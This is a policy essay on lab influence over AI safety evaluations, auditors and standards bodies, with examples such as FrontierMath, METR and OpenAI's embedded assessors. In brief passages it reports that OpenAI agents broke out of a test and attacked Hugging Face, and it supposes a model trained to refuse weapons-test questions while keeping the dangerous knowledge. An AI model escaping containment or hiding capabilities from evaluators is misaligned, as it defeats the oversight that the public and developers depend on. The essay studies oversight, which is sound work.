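If someone draws the five tests at random, there are 252 possible sets, and the unsafe model passes 21 of them. So q is 21/252, or about 8%, and a pass raises confidence in the model's safety from 50% to about 92%. But the lab may know which seven tests its unsafe model passes. If it picks all five from those seven, the model is certain to pass, and confidence stays at 50%.

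Suppose the lab picks only three tests that it knows it passes, and someone draws the other two at random from the remaining seven. The unsafe model passes four of those seven, so it passes both tests in 6 of the 21 possible pairs, and a pass gives 78% confidence that a model is safe.

Excluding the lab entirely also has a drawback. Suppose outsiders know only six of the ten tests, and the unsafe model fails just one of those six. If they draw five of the six at random, they will miss that one test a sixth of the time, and a pass will mean the model is about 86% likely to be safe.

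| Who chooses the five tests | Chance that an unsafe model passes | Confidence after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Random draw from all ten | 8% | 92% |
| Outsiders, who know only six | 17% | 86% |
| Lab picks three, two drawn at random | 29% | 78% |
| Lab picks all five | 100% | 50% |

An honest auditor can't correct for a lab's influence over the test. If ten honest auditors each reran the lab's five tests, confidence would still be 50%. They can't report results from tests that nobody ran, though they could tell readers who chose the five, which would at least warn people not to rely on the result.

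In this example, excluding the lab is better than letting it pick three tests, but that depends on the numbers. If the lab picked only one test and someone drew the other four at random from the rest, confidence would be 89%, higher than the outsiders reach alone. If the lab picked two, confidence would be 85%, slightly lower than the outsiders reach alone. And if the outsiders' six tests had included none of the three that the model fails, they would have learned nothing from a pass.

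The example assumes that the tests never give a wrong result, that the outsider knows how they were chosen, and that nobody changes the model afterwards. It also assumes that the outsiders are missing two of the three most revealing tests. That may well be the case, because a lab learns about some failures only during training, where outsiders can't see them. If the outsiders' six tests were instead a random sample of the ten, drawing five from them would be as good as drawing five from all ten. The 50% starting point is arbitrary. Someone who began at 90% would end at 99% after a random draw, but would stay at 90% if the lab had picked every test.

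A lab can steer a test without acting in bad faith. Its engineers will naturally propose the tests they already run, and they have probably spent months improving the model to pass them.

### Auditors chosen and paid by the companies they audit

A well-chosen set of tests doesn't help much if the auditor misreports the results. Suppose someone draws the five tests at random, but the auditor reports half of all failures as passes. An unsafe model would then pass 54% of the time, and a pass would raise confidence that the model is safe only to about 65%.

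The best evidence on how an auditor's incentives affect its reports comes from a two-year experiment in Gujarat, India, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). Many industrial plants in the state had to have a private auditor measure their pollution every year, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The researchers randomly moved about half of 473 plants to a different system, in which they assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent engineers to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid these auditors more for accurate readings.

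Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates (fine dust and soot), but the repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. The plants also cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the worst polluters cut the most. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully under the new one, so their incentives seem to have mattered more than their character.

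The researchers changed several things at once, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from the payment, the random assignment or the repeat checks. All three are harder to arrange for AI. An engineer can measure a chimney's emissions again a week after the auditor, but a lab may have replaced its model by then, and outsiders can't repeat a test on an unreleased model without the lab's permission. There are also too few frontier labs and qualified evaluators for random assignment to work as it did with hundreds of plants.

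The Gujarat auditors measured pollution against a limit that neither they nor the plants had written. The experiment therefore shows what better incentives can do when the test is sound, but it gives no reason to think those incentives would help if the test lets unsafe models through.

### FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems that the research organisation Epoch AI published in November 2024. At the time, leading models solved fewer than 2% of them. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved about 25%. The same day, Epoch AI disclosed that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark.

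Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems didn't know about OpenAI's role. Epoch AI said its contract had prevented it from disclosing the partnership until around the time of o3's launch, and that it should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. OpenAI owned most of the problems and had access to them and their solutions, except for a separate set that Epoch AI was holding back for its own checks. OpenAI had agreed not to train on the problems, but only verbally.

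There is no public evidence that OpenAI broke this agreement. When Epoch AI tested the released version of o3 in April 2025, the model scored about 10%, lower than in December, but the drop could have several innocent explanations. OpenAI had given the model more computing power in December, the released model was a different version, and Epoch AI used a larger, updated set of problems. Still, an outsider who saw the score in December had no way to rule out that OpenAI had broken the agreement.

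Unlike in the example with ten tests, OpenAI could have gained an advantage on FrontierMath without picking easy problems. A company that knows the questions can prepare its model for them, which breaks the assumption that nobody changes the model after the tests are chosen. This preparation would raise the score on a mathematics benchmark. But the company would want a low score on a test of whether its model can help make a weapon, and it could train the model to refuse only those questions while leaving the dangerous knowledge in place.

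The problems Epoch AI holds back are a partial remedy, because a lab can't prepare for questions it has never seen. This works only if the test's developers can refuse to give those problems to the company paying them.

### Who pays the evaluators

Small non-profits do much of the outside testing of frontier models. The best known is METR, which is funded by donations. METR says it has not accepted funding from AI companies, and it can't take donations from frontier lab employees. Its supporters include foundations, individual donors and the UK's AI Security Institute. In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. It received $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024, according to CNBC (2026).

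However, METR uses large amounts of free access to the labs' models for research and engineering as well as evaluations, and it depends on the labs for information. Although a lab can't cut METR's budget over an unfavorable report, it can decline to invite METR back.

Other evaluators take money from the labs. Anthropic is paying Accenture, the consulting firm, to embed staff from its AI business, Faculty. Anthropic said it did so because the work was urgent and there was no settled way to fund independent evaluation. It thinks the money should come from pooled or government sources in the long term, which would be closer to the central fund in Gujarat. OpenAI also offers to pay outside assessors and says that no payment depends on the result. That rules out the most direct financial pressure, but an auditor still has to ask whether an unfavourable report would lose it business, as Suresh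 Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC.

It is less clear who is paying for the work at OpenAI of Apollo Research, which studies whether models might secretly act against their developers' intentions. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire, another of its assessors, for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned it down.

Some evaluators also have personal ties to lab staff. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts lab staff. An accountant would normally have to step aside from auditing people they had lived with or dated. In such a small field, a rule that strict might leave almost nobody to do the work, but it is fair to expect evaluators to disclose these ties, as METR did.

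### METR at Anthropic

In his September essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like access". They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trained them. He compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks. Banks can't dismiss their supervisors, but Gyges objects that Anthropic could take away any authority METR had.

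Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started to receive this access. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story, six METR employees have company computers, office space, and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information, or model architecture.

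Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing what was redacted. Other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, a non-profit reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in one of Anthropic's risk reports, has the lowest of three tiers of access and needs approval to publish. A few days earlier, Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more flexible.

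Two reports that METR published on 5 November show how redactions work in practice, although they came from an earlier arrangement with Anthropic. METR spent 11 weeks examining whether AI was speeding up the company's research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR saw internal performance data, staffing figures and surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks.

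METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by disclosing that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, and it listed the kinds of evidence it couldn't discuss. Readers know roughly what is missing but can't check whether it supports the conclusions. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted this in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He argued that publishing exactly what was driving the speed-up would be commercially harmful and could show other developers how to go faster.

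That is a reasonable concern. Anthropic chose what to remove from the report, and the redaction protects both the public from a dangerous disclosure and the company from competitors. Outsiders can't tell which reason mattered more, though a government agency that could see the unredacted report might be able to.

METR has published conclusions that Anthropic can't have welcomed. It said the company's public risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. At the time, Anthropic was preparing to go public, and its chief executive had recently called on the industry to slow down. This is evidence against the view that METR is too close to the labs to criticise them.

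In the other report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its models of mid-July were low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed the company's early-warning threshold already. METR could disagree with Anthropic about whether the models had crossed the threshold, but Anthropic had set it.

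### OpenAI's embedded assessors

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, matched Amodei's promise the day it appeared. On 16 November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The assessors can see some of the resources OpenAI's own researchers use, including unreleased models, source code and training data, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

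Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes as thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms at length:

- Apollo has six people inside OpenAI for four months. They will assess whether training encouraged models to undermine their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice if a model did so. Apollo will publish two reports.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. A second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring systems, still needs an agreement on scope.
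- Transluce has six weeks to examine the quality of OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour. It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training. Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish some findings.

OpenAI acknowledges that METR's assignment is narrower than METR proposed. METR had wanted to survey misbehaviour broadly and analyse internal incidents. Within the chosen training run, however, METR can set its own priorities and design its own experiments. In terms of the ten tests, OpenAI chose the pool, and METR can draw any tests it likes from it. This arrangement is better than rerunning the company's tests, but METR can't find a problem in a training run it isn't allowed to examine.

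None of the four assignments is to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which was the main job in Amodei's proposal. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think the programme falls far short of what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees.

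If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, an engineer might say that a monitoring system was off for a week. If OpenAI won't confirm this and Apollo can't establish it from the logs, Apollo can report only that OpenAI declined to confirm something and how that limits its conclusions.

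This rule has some justification, because employees can be wrong and a company shouldn't have to answer publicly for every rumour. OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential material, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. It also told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, and that it expects these relationships to deepen.

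Because standards are lacking, the labs could end up helping to write the rules for audits as well as the tests. They are now working out how long evaluators should stay, whom they may talk to and who decides on redactions, and OpenAI says it wants to use what it learns to help establish best practices for the industry. Evaluators are taking part too. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR proposed that developers should allow private interviews with staff and prompt publication. Staff of METR and Apollo also helped write *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which sets out proposals for outside audits. Evaluators have their own interest in these rules, since their work depends on access, but on this point their interest is closer to the public's than the labs' is.

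### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators often need employees to tell them where to look, so a dispute at OpenAI in autumn 2026 caused particular concern. Around the beginning of October, the company fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR and another non-profit, Redwood Research, when they investigated an attack by OpenAI's agents. In July, the agents had broken out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

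Korbak says OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes his post: "To be clear, talking to METR was my job." Balesni says OpenAI told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. Wang says the stated reason for her firing was that she had accessed an executive's email. She says she once needed that access for work and later couldn't get the IT department to remove it.

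OpenAI denies punishing anyone for raising safety concerns. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes the company as saying that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". OpenAI also said that all three researchers had broken its policies more than once, and that the violations went beyond work with an outside evaluator, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). METR declined to comment.

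No public evidence settles which account is right. OpenAI may have legal reasons not to publish what it knows about former employees, and the researchers can't easily prove that they didn't share something. In their letter to OpenAI's leadership, they asked the company to preserve people's ability to monitor how models reason, let its researchers talk openly with others in the field, and keep its promise to embed outside auditors. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with all three requests.

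The dismissals could discourage other employees from speaking to evaluators even if OpenAI had good reasons for them. An engineer who doesn't know what Korbak did wrong can't be sure of avoiding it. Balesni told his followers that former colleagues were afraid their phones would be searched, though this is only his account. Thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* reports that the letter also urged OpenAI to spell out how employees may work with outside organisations. The November agreements partly do this by listing approved employees. But all three researchers consider the programme a retreat from Altman's promise, and say its structure makes it easy for OpenAI to hide things.

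### What the new audit laws require

Under all these arrangements, a lab can decide who gets access and when it ends. Graham Steele, a former US Treasury official, says that even outside evaluators are vulnerable to undue pressure if the companies hire them (*In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls*, Associated Press, in the Los Angeles Times). Several US states have started to put outside audits into law.

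| Law | Status | What it does | What auditors check against |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 813 (California) | Signed September 2026 | Sets out how independent verification organisations can assess AI systems | State law |
| AB 1405 (California) | Signed September 2026 | Creates a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for their conduct | Sets no test for AI systems, as far as is known |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Audits begin in 2028 | Requires annual independent audits | Compliance with the law |
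| FRONTIER Act (federal) | Introduced July 2026, not passed | Would have the government license verification organisations | Safety criteria |

The two California laws deal mainly with who may audit and how. According to CIO Dive, AB 1405's registry includes standards for auditors' independence, transparency and integrity. The registry would be a public counterpart to the certificates SAFA plans to issue. A registry can keep out auditors with obvious conflicts of interest, but a registered auditor can still run a weak test.

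The idea of licensed verifiers comes largely from Fathom, a non-profit that proposed a market for them in 2025 and helped draft language for the FRONTIER Act. Its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, told CNBC that without government oversight, evaluators who depend on the labs for revenue might "start rubber-stamping stuff". The Gujarat experiment supports his concern but also suggests that a licence isn't enough, because the auditors there worked under an official scheme and still misreported most violations. If labs can choose and pay their own licensed verifiers, the verifiers still have much of the old incentive to please them.

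Anthropic and OpenAI both supported the California bills, and OpenAI's Chris Lehane told a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act that the company backed the act's provision on verifiers. The labs' support doesn't mean the bills are weak, because an audit law would also bind their competitors. But it does make it more important to examine who will write the safety criteria.

Illinois has gone furthest in making audits compulsory. The lawyer Jonathan Tam notes that its annual compliance audits start in 2028, while the federal proposals have yet to become law. Illinois followed an approach that California adopted in 2025 in SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report whose lead writer is Scott Singer, explains that under this approach the state trusts the labs to design their own ways of managing risk, requires them to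 publish these, and gives public bodies powers to verify the labs' claims.

Under SB 53, a large developer must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how the developer takes account of national and international standards and industry best practice. If an auditor in Illinois checks a lab against such a framework, the lab will have written much of the test and may have helped write the standards the framework cites.

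Suppose one lab promises in its framework to "assess biological risks before major releases", and another promises that two outside teams will each spend 200 hours trying to get dangerous instructions out of the model. An honest auditor might confirm that both labs kept their promises, but the public would learn much only from the second result. The first lab would also be less likely to fail. A compliance audit can therefore reward vague promises, unless the law or a regulator sets how specific a framework must be. The Carnegie report lists the level of detail in these frameworks among the choices California still has to make.

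Anyone can read public frameworks, unlike a committee's confidential drafts, and see that the first lab promised less. An auditor could also report what a framework leaves out, as long as the law lets the auditor report more than whether the lab complied.

California will also need more people who can do this work, and Ziosi and colleagues call for a stronger system of evaluation in their report. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff. The authors' own careers show how small the field is. One works at Transluce, which is now assessing OpenAI. Another has moved to Anthropic, an adviser to the report has joined OpenAI, and a third author now works for the California Office of Emergency Services. Ziosi and colleagues disclose these moves and say that those who changed jobs had finished their work on the report first. OpenAI's protocols for its assessors include cool-off periods, which can reduce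 the temptation to go easy on a future employer, but long ones may deter some of the few qualified people from becoming auditors.

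## Rules that limit company influence without losing company knowledge

Cool-off periods apply to auditors who may later want a job at a lab. Other safeguards apply earlier, while people are writing and approving the standard that auditors will use. Most let the labs' engineers keep contributing, and several have a long history in other industries. But each blocks only some of the ways a company can influence a standard.

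### Limits on voting

The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) requires the US standards developers it accredits to balance the interests of the people who vote on a standard. A developer must sort these voting members into interest categories, such as producers, users and those with a general interest. For a safety standard, ANSI's traditional test is that no category has more than a third of the voting members. For other standards, no category should have a majority.

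The one-third limit fits the two-thirds majority that many US committees require. Suppose thirty people vote on a standard and ten of them work for AI developers. If those ten oppose a draft and the other twenty support it, it passes with exactly two-thirds. But if one of the twenty abstains, the draft gets 19 of 29 votes, just under two-thirds, and fails. The cap stops the developers from deciding a vote alone, but they need very little help to block a draft.

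A committee loses little knowledge under this rule because an engineer without a vote can still attend, explain and comment. The main difficulty is finding enough people for the other seats. If few consumers or academics volunteer, the committee has to work with fewer voting members or accept a poor balance.

Companies can also get around the categories. A consultant who earns most of her income from a lab might register under "general interest", and a company that resells the lab's models might register as a user. A cap on one vote leaves later votes unprotected. In the dispute over plastic conduit, the expert panel approved the new product, but the steel companies then packed the annual meeting with their supporters. Countries vote on JTC 21's drafts, so a cap would have to apply inside each national committee, and a multinational could still take seats on several.

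### Published names and minutes

If a standards body publishes its experts' employers and clients, outsiders can see when several apparently separate consultants work for the same company. Published minutes can show who asked for a change and who objected. Publication costs little, but experts may speak less freely in meetings and bargain in private calls instead. Companies may also withhold technical details that they would have shared in confidence.

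In May 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory asked the European Commission for the affiliations of JTC 21's experts and for the agendas and minutes of the working group that was drafting EN 18286. In July it complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. The group wanted the Commission to publish affiliations, minutes and working documents, have consultants name their clients, and improve the balance of interests.

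In its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), the European Commission denied responsibility for what the standards bodies produce and how. The Ombudswoman thought this was hard to reconcile with recent court rulings. She opened an inquiry on 26 September 2025 and sent the Commission 13 questions in a letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*. She cited a 2016 ruling in which the EU's Court of Justice expected the Commission to monitor the standards bodies' work in detail, and a 2024 ruling that harmonised standards form part of EU law.

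In its February 2026 reply, the European Commission accepted that it had to monitor the process, but said it did not hold the experts' affiliations or receive agendas or minutes directly. Five officials from the AI Office unit that follows JTC 21 can open the committee's folders on its online document platform. But the platform shows only which national body appointed an expert, so the officials can't use it to count how many members work for Google. Under the committee's code of conduct, participants who use information from outside the official minutes are also not to reveal one another's identity or affiliation without consent.

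The Commission said it had to keep the papers private because releasing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. It argued that the 2024 ruling doesn't cover drafts, agendas or minutes, since a standard becomes part of EU law only when the Commission cites it in the Official Journal. It had not cited any AI standard at the time, but it has since cited EN 18286. By this reasoning, the public now has a strong claim to read the finished standard, though it still has no claim to learn who shaped it.

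Corporate Europe Observatory had suggested borrowing the rules for the Commission's own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission objected that this would bar every company that provides AI systems and deprive the committee of expertise it needs. That is a good reason not to copy the conflict rule, but it doesn't justify hiding affiliations, since a Google engineer can stay on the committee while the public knows that she works for Google. The Commission's only response on publishing names and documents was that someone would first have to assess the effect on CEN-CENELEC's business model.

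The two sides also disagreed about who sits on the committee. Corporate Europe Observatory had classed 55% of the members it found as representing companies or consultancies. The Commission cited a survey by the committee's own task group on inclusiveness, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of respondents. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reports that 146 of 195 eligible people responded. More than half of 146 could be as few as 74 people, or 38% of the 195, so the survey does not show whether business has a majority. A freelance consultant might also have ticked "independent" in the survey but been counted as a consultancy by Corporate Europe Observatory. A public list of members' employers and clients would resolve most of this disagreement.

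On 30 April 2026 the European Ombudsman thanked the Commission for explaining how it monitors the work and includes different groups, but considered the transparency problem unresolved. She noted that the Court had not decided whether the public interest might also require releasing minutes and participant lists. She asked for a meeting to discuss whether the Commission had legal means to demand more openness from the standards bodies.

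On 27 November, the European Ombudsman asked the Commission to ensure greater transparency from the organisations that develop the AI standards. The Ombudsman can't force an EU institution to comply, and the Commission is not known to have answered yet. In October, the Commission proposed a revision of the EU's standardisation rules that may soon give it a stronger legal basis for doing what she asked. The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* reports that the proposal contains new transparency and accountability requirements for standards bodies. The European Parliament and the Council still have to agree to it.

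### Paying for seats, and pooling the money

The EU already pays some groups to take part in standards work. According to the European Commission, average annual grants are €1.37 million for the consumer organisation ANEC, €833,000 for the environmental group ECOS and €366,000 for the trade union confederation ETUC. Small Business Standards received €1.65 million. These grants total about €4.2 million, but they cover standards of every kind, so only part of the money goes to work on AI.

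This funding has given some of the groups an active role. ANEC has experts in all of JTC 21's working groups, and Small Business Standards holds the influential post of convenor in the group that drafted EN 18286. ECOS, however, seems to follow the AI work without taking much part in the technical discussions. A small software company may also want lighter requirements than a consumer group does, so a funded seat for one doesn't represent the other.

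Small grants that last for several years would help civil society experts learn how standards are written and stay involved. Money for an occasional meeting isn't enough. For *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 experts on AI standards, one of whom thought a newcomer would need more than 18 months to feel comfortable in the process. Another said that well-paid people from large technology companies spend 80 hours a week on standards, while civil society experts struggle to find five. Some interviewees also said that broader participation had slowed the work, because people who came and went reopened questions that others had nearly settled. However, groups that depend on the Commission for multi-year grants may hesitate to criticise it.

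Pooled funding limits the pressure a large donor can put on a standards body or an auditor. Companies pay into a common fund under a fixed formula, and someone else decides how to spend the money, as in the Gujarat experiment. Contributions have to be compulsory, because otherwise a company that dislikes a decision can stop paying.

The Financial Accounting Standards Board once relied heavily on voluntary contributions and sales of its publications. In 2002 Congress gave it income from a compulsory fee on listed companies. Two years later the board won its long dispute over whether companies must count stock options as an expense, though the accounting scandals of the time had also weakened the opposition. Companies can still ask Congress to overrule the board, and the fee does not prevent this.

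### Appeals, expiry dates and separate certifiers

An appeal can correct a chair who declared consensus too early or an official who interpreted a standard unfairly against a competitor, as happened to Hydrolevel. It works badly when the people hearing it consider only whether anyone broke the rules. The maker of plastic conduit lost its appeal because no one had broken them. Appeals also take time, and a company that wants delay can afford more of them than a charity can.

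After the Commission cites a harmonised standard, EU law lets a member state or the European Parliament object that the standard doesn't meet the law's requirements. The Commission can then keep the citation, restrict it or withdraw it. A consumer group can't object itself and must persuade a government or the Parliament to do so. Companies may already have built their procedures around the standard by the time one of them objects.

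An expiry date gives people who lost an argument a fixed opportunity to reopen it, and it removes tests that no longer suit current models. ANSI withdraws an American National Standard if nobody has revised or reaffirmed it within ten years, although frontier AI would need a much shorter period. But a company can get rid of a strict standard by stalling its replacement. One remedy is to keep the old requirements in force until a new text is ready, while tests and thresholds expire every year or two. The committee would then have to reconsider the parts that go out of date fastest without redoing everything else.

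Separating the writer of a standard from the certifier makes it harder for one organisation to write a vague requirement and then interpret it generously for a paying customer. It also loses some useful feedback, because certifiers learn which clauses companies misunderstand. They can still share this through public comments without controlling the text. Separation fails if the same few labs fund both organisations, or if the test is easy, even when the certifier applies it honestly.

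### The electricity model

In August 2003 a blackout cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. The industry's reliability rules were voluntary, and investigators found that companies had broken several of them. Congress responded in 2005 by authorizing binding standards. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) then chose the industry's existing body, now called the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), to write and enforce them.

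Anyone can ask NERC for a new standard. A drafting team, mostly of industry experts, writes the text and answers public comments. Registered voters then vote in ten segments, including transmission owners, generators, large customers, small customers and government bodies. To pass, a draft needs responses from at least three-quarters of those who signed up for the ballot and two-thirds of the weighted vote. Every segment with at least ten voters has the same weight, but a segment with only three has three-tenths of that weight, so small customers have little influence if few of them register.

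If the draft passes, it goes to NERC's independent board and then to FERC. FERC can approve it or send it back, and can order NERC to write a standard on a particular subject, but it can't write the standard itself. FERC must give due weight to NERC's technical expertise. Companies that break an approved standard can be fined more than $1 million a day for each violation.

FERC has used these powers. When NERC submitted its first 107 standards, FERC approved 83 of them in 2007, ordered improvements to 56 of those, and held back the other 24 until it had more information. It can also act quickly. After gunmen damaged a California substation in 2013, FERC gave NERC 90 days in March 2014 to produce a physical security standard, and approved one that November. FERC also made NERC remove the word "widespread" from a passage on the kind of grid instability companies had to guard against, because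 companies could have used it to exclude important sites.

In 2010 FERC, the US energy regulator, objected that companies could vote down a standard they would have to meet, even when FERC had ordered it. NERC, which writes the reliability standards for the power grid, changed its rules so that its board could step in. The board first used this power in 2024, after voters rejected drafts on how solar, wind and battery plants should behave during disturbances on the grid.

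Cold-weather rules for power plants show how slow the model can be. In February 2011 a freeze shut down power stations in Texas and neighbouring states. Staff from FERC and NERC recommended better protection for the plants, but the industry got only voluntary guidance. After another cold spell in 2018 they recommended a mandatory standard. NERC was still drafting it in February 2021, when a storm left more than 4.5 million Texas homes and businesses without power. Texas attributed 246 deaths to the storm. FERC approved the first cold-weather requirements that August, and they took effect in April 2023, twelve years after the 2011 freeze. FERC shares the blame with the industry, because it could have ordered a standard in 2011.

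North America has not had another blackout on the scale of 2003, although it is hard to know how much of this is due to the standards. The model does show that companies can draft and vote on binding rules while a public authority with its own engineers corrects some of the weak ones. The model may be harder to use for AI. Utilities have more reason than frontier labs to welcome strict rules, because they suffer when a neighbour's failure spreads across the grid and many can recover the cost of compliance from their customers. Grid failures are also much easier to see than a dangerous AI ability that nobody has tested for.

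The European Commission has part of FERC's role, since it requests harmonised standards and decides whether to cite them. According to its reply to the Ombudsman, about a dozen officials reviewed all the draft AI standards in February 2025 and found problems with how detailed the requirements were. Under the Commission's checklist, a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices and its tests should be reproducible. If officials apply this strictly, a clause such as "carry out appropriate testing" should fail. But refusing a late standard leaves companies without one, so the Commission is under pressure to accept a mediocre text. FERC can reject a revision and leave the previous standard in force, but the Commission can't do this when a standard is the first of its kind.

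### Who controls the faster bodies

All these safeguards take time, and AI models change faster than most committees work. Oxford researchers Roberts and Ziosi propose dividing the work. Formal standards bodies would handle "trailing-edge" issues, where good practice is already understood. More specialised organisations would handle "leading-edge" ones, such as how to test the newest models. Roberts and Ziosi call these organisations regulatory intermediaries and give industry consortia and government AI safety institutes as examples.

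For instance, ISO could require a developer to test for dangerous biological abilities before release, record the results and name someone responsible for acting on them. An intermediary would publish the test and update it every few months, so ISO would not have to revise its standard each time a new model made the old test useless.

Roberts and Ziosi considered replacing the formal bodies, as happened when the IETF overtook ISO on internet protocols. They rejected this because companies needed common protocols for their own products to work, whereas safety standards mainly protect other people and so need outside pressure. They also considered using ISO's fast-track procedures more, but thought these would still be too slow and would weaken scrutiny.

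Their study used fairness in language models as its example, and they don't claim the results hold for every safety problem. But the example shows why a formal body can't settle everything. One interviewee said it would be illegal in Britain to apply a standard based on an American rule of thumb that compares the selection rates of different groups. A worldwide committee could still agree on how to measure and report such differences, and let each country set its own limits.

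The problem with the proposal is that intermediaries would write the tests, which can matter more to a lab than the general requirement. Several interviewees thought some large technology companies had great influence in formal standards bodies, but said that OpenAI and several other developers of advanced AI were largely absent. These developers preferred faster organisations that produce similar documents. OpenAI, however, reports participating in ISO/IEC's AI subcommittee, though a company can participate without doing much. If the interviewees are right, a voting cap at ISO would miss some of the labs that most need watching.

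A consortium such as the Frontier Model Forum answers to its member companies, while a government institute answers to ministers but may depend on the labs for access and on politicians for its budget. Roberts and Ziosi found that two consortia, MLCommons and the Partnership on AI, already had formal links to ISO/IEC's AI committees, while the government institutes' links seemed weak. Without a deliberate effort to change this, consortia could become the main suppliers of tests simply because they already have these links.

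EU law may soon give outside organisations a larger role in setting standards. The Brussels Times reports that the Commission's October proposal would allow wider use of external technical specifications and let other standards organisations contribute when a need is urgent or highly specialised. In principle, this could help a body such as Appia get its specifications into the European system sooner. Lawmakers could, for example, recognise only bodies that publish their member lists and limit the labs' share of votes, and let the Commission withdraw recognition at short notice. A public institute could also keep some tests secret from the labs, regardless of who wrote the published tests.

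### The safeguards in four bodies

The table applies the safeguards to two European processes and two industry bodies. "Unknown" means that no public information settles the point.

| Safeguard | JTC 21 | Code of Practice | Appia | SAFA (planned) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on one interest group's votes | None at European level, where countries vote | Not applicable, since appointed experts decided the text | Unknown | Unknown |
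| Published affiliations and minutes | No | Drafters named and drafts published, but not minutes of the provider workshops | Member companies named, drafting records unknown | Unknown |
| Paid seats for civil society and academics | EU grants for four organisations | Unknown | Advisory board planned, payment unknown | Unknown |
| Pooled funding | Partly, though employers pay for their own experts' time | The Commission ran the process, full funding unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
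| Appeals | Yes, and governments or Parliament can object after citation | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Expiry date | No, but a review within five years | No fixed date known, though the AI Act provides for reviews | Unknown | Unknown |
| Writer separate from certifier | Yes, though some companies may assess themselves | Yes, the AI Office supervises compliance | Undecided | Undecided |
| Approval by a public authority | Yes, the Commission decides on citation | Yes, the Commission and member states assessed it | None for its own specifications | None reported |

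JTC 21 has more of these safeguards than the others, but it lacks the one that would let outsiders check whether the rest work. The main weakness in drafting the Code was that large developers had closer access to the drafters; there was no vote for companies to pack. Publishing full minutes of the provider workshops, and each written comment with the drafters' answer, would have taken little effort and left the developers free to explain their objections.

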